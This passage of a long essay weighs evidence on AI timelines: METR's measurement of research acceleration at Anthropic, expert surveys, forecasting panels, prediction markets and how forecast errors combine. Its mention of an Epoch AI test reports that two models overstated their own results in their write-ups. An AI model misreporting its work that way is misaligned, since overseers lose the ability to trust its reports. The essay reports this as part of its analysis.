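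The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI contributes enough to its own improvement for the feedback to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated from the measurements available in September 2026 that this contribution would have to be five to ten times stronger. After the November update, he added that the length of real-work tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly since June than *AI 2027* had projected.

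The task lengths are a serious problem for the original model, which relied on the 80% horizon, but a smaller one for the uplift model, because engineers can get a great deal of help from agents that often fail, as long as they catch the failures. The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether the feedback can sustain itself. In the median case of the group's December model, improvements in research taste could not sustain an explosion either, and Naam himself expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. They disagree most about what happens once people are no longer involved in the research. In August the group lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff after accounting for a delay it had overlooked. A better algorithm makes AI more capable only after a company has trained a new model with it.

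## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Simulations of automated research need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up work inside an AI company, and until late 2026 outsiders could only guess. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic let a small team from METR examine its internal records. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

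### What METR saw and found

METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and data on how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. They also saw headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

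The main remaining measurement uses Anthropic's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year produced roughly as much improvement as the previous two. The calculation includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other methods give different results.

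| Calculation | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Comparison that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with Claude Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest of METR's analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 |

The first row comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the third and last from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that nearly all of METR's variations came out around two. It also reports Ord's objection. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a jump that doesn't repeat. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year but has just risen 19 in one year.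 If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

METR's finding about compute slightly weakens this objection. If training compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, the earlier trend should contain jumps of the same kind. But big runs are rare, and a single year might include one by chance.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a quarter faster than that, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The comparison with other companies gives a smaller figure, possibly because Anthropic was catching up or tuned its models less closely to the tests. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

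The index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a right answer. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, or it may have sped up more, since mathematics scores have risen at about their old pace while AI has begun solving famous open problems. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

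### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year was presumably lower.

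Little of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. This evidence is consistent with METR's estimate, but also with a much lower one.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so some of that money could have contributed through experiments, data or staff. But if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, such inputs can explain little of it. Readers can't settle the disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic removed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that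 the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no clear shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in its current view.

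### Whether a twelvefold gain is believable

In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff using the best internal model reported that it made them 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

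A twelvefold gain is more compatible with a mere doubling of progress than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. In her calculation, AI speeds up only the algorithms, which are one of the two parts of effective compute:

overall speed = a × speed of algorithmic progress + (1 − a)

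Here a is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and a speed of 1 is the old pace. If a is between one-half and two-thirds, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

If experiments and people matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, the range Cotra uses, people must work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so people must keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. She estimates that they would need to work roughly ten times as fast, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

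The next table applies the first two steps to METR's whole range, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

| Total acceleration | Speed with AI's contribution alone | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 | About 2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 to 4.2 | 12 to 18 |

The method squares the speed of algorithmic progress, so a range of a little over twofold in the acceleration becomes a ninefold range in the uplift. The staff's figure of 12 falls within that range, but so would almost any figure they could have given. The agreement Cotra finds between her estimate and the polls therefore only weakly supports either one.

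### Anthropic's own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. Growth would still look rapid if February's figure were off by a factor of six, but the August figure depends on how a model classifies who led a piece of work.

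Automating 26% of the work also wouldn't produce a large uplift by itself. If Claude took over that share and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. Most of a fourfold or larger uplift would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%. Staff likewise told METR that research had sped up mainly through AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

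Counts of code are less useful. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to its October securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Even if the two figures were measured somewhat differently, METR's findings don't suggest that research sped up nearly that much between the spring and the summer.

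Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a threshold at which AI makes progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. In the public version of an August report, the company said it had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it called it "plausible" that it had, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold.

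The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic had promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it reached the threshold, so it had a reason to prefer the lower figure, at least until it was ready. It would have avoided this problem by acting when its estimate came close to 2.

### AI left alone with a research problem

AI has done much less well in tests where it works without researchers. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

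Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar that July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

These findings mostly don't conflict with METR's, because METR studied people working with AI, whereas both Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues studied AI working alone. If a researcher supplies ten ideas and Claude tests them all by the next day, research goes much faster even if Claude's own ideas are poor. The agents in the July study were good at engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's time. McCandlish, too, notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

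Anthropic's 26% is harder to reconcile with the tests. Much of a company's research is more routine than inventing a new training method, so Claude could lead a quarter of it and still fail Epoch's task. Anthropic may also have used better models than Epoch did. But Epoch found that models exaggerated their own results, which is a reason for caution about a percentage that depends on models' ratings.

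The tests bear more on how long the acceleration can last than on whether it is real. As long as people choose the ideas, the number of good ideas they have and the time they take to judge results limit how much research can speed up. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do well at what the models failed at. However, both tests are small, with three problems in total, and models improved a great deal during 2026.

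### Who changed their dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report, and many others did the same. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speedup, said he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt called the findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

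Paul Christiano said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk had gone from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to severe within the next 6 to 12 months.

Patel, a podcaster, changed his own forecast by more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. METR's report was one of his reasons, but he had been changing his mind for three months as he watched AI progress on problems with checkable answers. A reader objected that AI was nowhere near this useful in an ordinary job. Patel replied, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are held back by their inability to learn on the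 job. His new date relies on AI automating AI research first.

Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes, because he already believed what the companies were saying. Six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Without a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

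Sceptics still expected later dates. Ege Erdil, who worked on the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, gives AI around a 20% chance of outperforming every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two agreed that the gap between their views was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case. Ramez Naam, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in September, remained unconvinced after the report. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and he called the company irresponsible for withholding the evidence.

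### What the revisions say about the earlier dates

METR's report was about how fast one company was progressing in 2026, which forecasters had needed to know all along. It contained no new information about 2028. Suppose a milestone needs six more years of progress at Anthropic's old rate. Someone who thought in October that the company was moving 1.2 times as fast would have expected to wait five years. Changing that number to 1.9 shortens the wait to 3.2 years. So any forecast that depended on this number and had a margin of only a few months was far more precise than anyone outside Anthropic could have justified.

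The report has reduced that uncertainty but not removed it. The table shows how long the same milestone would take across METR's range, first if the present speed continues and then if it doubles every year.

| Present speed | Wait if the speed stays constant | Wait if the speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

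Uncertainty about the present speed of progress shifts the forecast date by less than a year if progress keeps accelerating this quickly, and by more than two and a half years if it doesn't. METR's measurement therefore leaves open the most important question, whether the speed will keep rising. Another year of scores would help answer it, and could move the forecasts later as easily as earlier.

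The revisions show a mistake only where the earlier forecast had nearly ruled out what METR found, as Greenblatt's forecast and the AI Futures Project's August model did. Greenblatt, Patel and the AI Futures Project all moved in the same direction partly because they had read the same redacted report, so their November 2026 forecasts do not independently confirm one another. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, the dates in all three forecasts are probably too early.

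## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

The forecasters who changed their dates in November 2026 are a small group who read one another's work. Surveys, panels and markets collect the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people. Averaging many guesses cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that most of the group shares.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The team wrote to every author it could reach from six conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part in October 2023.

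The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. The team tried to limit this by paying participants and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The team did find that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did respond expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the rest. This bias suggests that the published dates are slightly late. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

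The surveys asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent matched three dates with three probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which, like the second, drew respondents from only two conferences.

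| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

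The survey's average forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Newspapers could fairly report that researchers expected it around 2047, but the survey was not evidence that they had ruled out the next few years.

### Every task and every occupation

Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents to the 2023 survey put it 69 years later, and the gap was even wider in the two earlier rounds.

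The team put the two questions to different random groups, so few respondents, if any, contradicted themselves. But groups chosen at random from the same population should give similar answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review for RAND, treat full automation as a later stage that also requires employers to deploy the machines. The questionnaire doesn't support that reading, because the team told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

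Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two other differences. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the group asked about occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date than thinking about tasks in general.

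A second change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for the year by which a milestone would be that likely. The other half were given a year and asked for the probability. For machines being able to do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The headline year of 2047 combines these two results, about 2040 and 2057.

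Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers, which show both effects before any curve fitting.

| Milestone | Median answer when asked for the wait until a 50% chance | Median answer when asked for the chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

Depending on the question, a typical AI researcher in 2023 thought machines able to do all human work by 2043 were as likely as not, fairly unlikely or almost impossible. Most respondents had probably never worked out a date before taking the survey, so the details of the question could easily shape their answers. Refining the statistics cannot fix this. When Adamczewski replaced the team's curves with ones that matched each person's answers exactly, the results barely changed.

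He recommends combining the two milestones and never quoting a single year. His own summary gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, but it leaves out a great deal of disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. On whether machines could do every occupation by 2100, many people were close to certain that they could and many others that they couldn't, so a median would describe hardly anyone.

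Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier dates. It asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. But this method assumes steady progress in one area, so it can't establish when machines will be able to do everything.

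### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May.

Under the institute's definition, an AGI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

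Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, the year of that agreement, rather than when the system would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date with an overall probability of 50% to around 2057. The panel might also take years to agree about a system that already met the definition, so AGI could arrive before the forecast date without the forecast being wrong.

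An earlier question asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid progress" best described events. The average expert answered 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute then changed the wording of its report.

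The panel's expectations of AI have risen. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, given that coding agents went from a novelty to a multibillion-dollar business in the same nine months. The second survey also came half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

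The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, which should make it easier to reach than the researchers' "every task". Yet the panel's median date in 2026 was three years later than the researchers' in 2023. The two groups contain different people, who answered differently worded questions, so the later date doesn't show that AI has fallen behind schedule.

### Metaculus and the betting markets

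The most quoted crowd forecast comes from Metaculus. Its main question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
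- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Today's best models can pass the exams and do the programming, so the forecast is mostly about the Turing test and the robot. An AI that could run a research laboratory but couldn't assemble the model car would not count. Sarma and colleagues still consider this an easier target than many definitions of AGI, and they point out that a question on any website has to be narrow enough to check. The choice of target tends to make the forecast's dates earlier than those from surveys.

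The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was around 2070 in 2020. By about February 2025 it had fallen to April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By late October it had risen to June 2033, with the middle half between October 2028 and June 2045. In about eight months, during a year when AI improved rapidly, the median had moved more than three years later and the spread had widened from under 12 years to nearly 17. A copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, nine months earlier than in October.

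A second question, about "weakly general" AI, involves no robot and requires less impressive results. In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. A few months later, the median for the more demanding question was more than three years after that date, though both are commonly described as Metaculus' date for AGI.

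Betting markets add little evidence. A copy of the main Metaculus question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, showed an expected date in 2036, but few people had traded on it. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that real-money prices in early 2026 implied a 40% chance on Kalshi that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 and a 9% chance on Polymarket of AGI by 2027. It doesn't give the rules for settling either bet, and without them the prices can't be compared with each other or with other forecasts.

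Even a busy market would be less reliable for distant dates, because bettors' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and the opposite contract pays $1 if it doesn't. With safe investments earning 4% a year, a dollar paid nine years from now is worth about 70 cents today. Someone completely sure that AGI won't arrive by then would have no reason to pay more than 70 cents for the second contract. The first could therefore trade at 30 cents, which looks like a 30% chance, even if every trader believed the true chance was zero. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on deposits. Sarma and colleagues add that a rich trader with a stake in an AI company could cheaply move the price in a thin market.

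### Dates that passed and milestones that came early

Experts have been naming dates for human-level AI since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, and arguably none discovered and proved an important new theorem until 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

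Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a study they first published in 2012. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts' dates were similar to the amateurs', and both were similar to the dates in predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is small. Only predictions whose dates had passed could be checked, so the study couldn't show who was right in the end. Still, the "every task" median in the 2023 survey and the expert median in the 2026 panel were both 24 years away when people gave them, which is uncomfortably within the same 15-to-25-year range.

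More recent predictions have often been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival in which superforecasters and specialists also made predictions about AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the subject gave 8.6%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold.

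Mathematics produced the largest errors in the researcher surveys too. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem by 2050, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In the December 2024 round, which had over 1,000 respondents, the date moved back to about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Less than two years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's own experts had given at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter had given 30% or less.

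AI programming performance soon reached or approached levels that experts had forecast for later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecasts for the best score on a hard coding benchmark as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

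Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd was among the more optimistic members of the panel, but he too greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2025 he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

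But the errors go in both directions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a prediction AI Forecast Ledger marks as a miss. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a survey about 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, as Todd acknowledges.

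These results suggest that the panels' AGI dates are more likely to be too late than too early. But the forecasters' largest errors were on mathematics, coding benchmarks and sales. The institute's AGI definition requires excellent performance in every office job, and the cautious forecasters have so far been right about the wider economy.

### Why skill at short-term questions may not carry over

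Forecasters earn a reputation on questions that resolve within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That advantage is large, but the events were less than a year away, while the median dates the institute's panel gives for AGI are more than twenty years away.

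AI systems are now skilled forecasters as well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on current events. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares the tournament results to exhibition matches but agrees that the gap between AI and human forecasters is now small. It would be natural to ask these systems when AGI will arrive.

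Forecasters, human or machine, cannot learn from feedback on this question because AGI can arrive only once. The Metaculus question is scheduled to stay open until 2199 if nothing resolves it sooner. An election forecaster, by contrast, sees hundreds of results and can correct a habit of overconfidence. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Good forecasters also start from how often similar events have happened, but there is no agreed set of similar events for a new technology that might do all human work. Forecasters will expect decades of gradual change if they compare it to electricity, but not if they compare it to the arrival of human beings.

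Timeline forecasts also usually depend on a condition, such as no deliberate slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. They have probably improved since then, but the institute is still working on a test to measure by how much.

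The disputed definition of AGI makes forecasting harder still, because forecasters have to predict both the technology and how a panel or a website's moderators will judge it. Election forecasters do not have this problem, because officials determine the result by counting votes. Knowing more about AI would not have helped a forecaster predict whether a judge would side with Musk or LeCun after the Riemann proof.

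Short-term accuracy appears to be little help in judging who is right on the long-term question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* tested this directly by splitting forecasters into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates was small enough to be chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what will follow from them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists likewise disagreed substantially about the risks of AI even after months of structured argument.

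Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would at least produce results to learn from. Such tournaments will help most if their questions cover things on which forecasters with early and late dates disagree. These forecasters mostly agree about benchmark scores. They disagree more about the speed of AI research inside a company, because those with early dates usually rely on AI accelerating its own development, while those with late dates usually assume it won't do so by much. METR's estimate for Anthropic moved so many forecasts in November because it was one of the first results on that speed.

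## How errors combine and decisions move the date

The arrival date of advanced AI depends on several uncertain numbers, and companies and governments can change some of them after a forecast is published. These are reasons not to name a fixed date, but they do not show that the date is far away, since the errors can make a forecast too early or too late.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

In its simplest form, the wait for a milestone is a division:

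wait in years = powers of ten of effective compute still needed / powers of ten gained per year

Epoch AI's data show effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. Multiplying Epoch's fivefold growth in training compute by Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold gain from algorithms gives 17.5-fold. A rate between the two, 14-fold, is about 1.15 powers of ten a year. At that rate, a milestone that needs between 100 and a million times today's effective compute (two to six powers of ten) is between 1.7 and 5.2 years away. If growth could also be half or double 1.15 powers of ten a year, the range widens to between 0.9 and 10.4 years.

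The wider range pairs the easiest requirement with the fastest progress, and the hardest with the slowest. Unrelated errors seldom combine in such an extreme way. If the forecaster is 80% sure that each input falls within its range, and the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for the wait is about 1.2 to 7.3 years.

A third uncertain factor might be how much AI's own help will change the speed of progress. If each of three independent factors is uncertain by a factor of two, the combined error is at worst a factor of eight. The likely error is smaller, a factor of 2<sup>√3</sup>, or about 3.3, because the squares of independent errors add on a logarithmic scale. A best guess of three years would then have a range of roughly 11 months to 10 years. To get a three-year wait right to within three months, a forecaster would have to know each factor to within about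 5%.

One bad factor can spoil a forecast even when the others are good. Cotra's model, for example, went wrong mainly on algorithms. She assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, so a ten-billion-fold increase would take 18 years, but it takes less than ten at the rate Epoch measured.

These calculations include only the errors a forecaster has thought of. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the authors of the AI Futures Project's simulation, got a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from it. Lifland and colleagues report that he found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong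 about everything", a possibility that no model input represents.

### When a large error costs only months

Forecasters who give narrow ranges can reasonably reply that when AI improves exponentially, even a large mistake about how good it has to be adds only a few doublings, and each doubling is short.

In the April 2026 revision by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo lowered both the task length an Automated Coder must handle and the doubling time. The table shows how the two changes affect a plain exponential that starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, METR's figure from that spring. Kokotajlo's own model is more complicated and gives earlier dates.

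| Task length required | Wait if horizons double every 5.5 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 60 months | 44 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 51 months | 37 months |

Dividing the requirement by three brings the date forward by six to nine months, while shortening the doubling time by barely a quarter brings it forward by 14 to 16 months. The reply therefore holds for errors in the requirement but not for errors in the doubling time.

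The factor of 3.3 overstates the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's simple uplift formula because it treats all three inputs as multipliers. Only the doubling time multiplies the answer, while the present gain and the target gain are inside a logarithm. If all three are uncertain by a factor of two, Kokotajlo's central estimate of a 21-month wait becomes a range of about 10 to 45 months, a combined factor of a little over two.

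The reply holds only if growth stays fast, though. If horizons took a year to double, the same threefold error would shift the date by 19 months. The forecaster must also know the requirement to within a few doublings. The medians of Cotra's anchors span 13 powers of ten, which is about 11 years of progress even at the current rate. The reply also fails if the scale doesn't measure the missing skill. If automated research depends on an ability to pick good problems, and coding scores don't measure that ability, more doublings of the coding score may not bring automated research any closer.

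A related reply is that uncertainty shrinks as the event gets nearer, which is true of uncertainty about speed. If a milestone is four powers of ten away and the speed might halve or double, the wait is 1.7 to 7 years. If the milestone is half a power of ten away, the wait is about 3 to 10 months.

Uncertainty about the requirement doesn't shrink just because time passes. Suppose the speed is known exactly and the milestone needs two to six more powers of ten, so the range of possible dates is 3.5 years wide. After 18 months of progress at the expected rate, the milestone needs 0.3 to 4.3 more, and the range is still 3.5 years wide. It narrows only if the forecaster learns something about the milestone. That is feasible for Automated Coder, because a company can see how much of the coding its engineers still have to do. It is much harder for AGI, because people disagree about what would count.

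### Three methods that gave the same answer

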